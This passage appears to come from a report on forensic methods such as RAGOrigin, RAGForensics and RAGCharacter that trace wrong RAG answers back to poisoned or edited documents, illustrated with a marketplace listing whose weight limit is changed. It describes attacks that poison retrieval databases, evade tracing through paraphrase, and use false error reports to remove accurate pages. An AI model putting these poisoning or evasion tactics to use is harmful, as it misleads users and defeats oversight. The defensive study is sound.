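Every method here except TRACE needs someone to notice the error first. Someone might discover a wrong weight limit when a rack breaks, but a changed ranking seldom looks like an error, because a shopper who sees a rack in fourth place cannot tell that it used to be ninth.

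If a rival seller complains, the marketplace could embed the listing's old text and calculate where the listing would have ranked without the edit. This needs only one new embedding and the logged scores of the other results. It would show how much the edit moved the listing, but not whether the edit was dishonest.

An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong so that the system removes the accurate page behind it. RAGForensics is especially exposed because its judging model does not check whether the answer is true. Zhang, Xin and colleagues acknowledge this risk for RAGOrigin and recommend human review before removal.

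Other errors come from the language model itself. To detect these, RAGOrigin asks the question without any documents and checks whether the same wrong answer appears. This test correctly identified 97% of such errors. RAGForensics removes the suspect passages and asks the question again. Neither test distinguishes a deliberate edit from an honest mistake in a listing.

Tran and colleagues warn that tracing can become less accurate when attackers paraphrase their claims or when malicious and clean documents together support an answer.

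The log must record which version of the text the system used. Suppose a seller raises the weight limit on a page from 15 kg to 45 kg on Monday and restores it on Friday, and a customer complains the following week. If the log contains only the page's identifier, the replay uses the restored text and gives the correct answer. RAGOrigin still worked after researchers added ten relevant texts per question between the error and the trace, but the poisoned texts were still in the database. RAGCharacter avoids the problem by storing the exact prompt. Storing an identifier and a version number would take less space, but it works only if the system keeps every old version and nobody can rewrite them.
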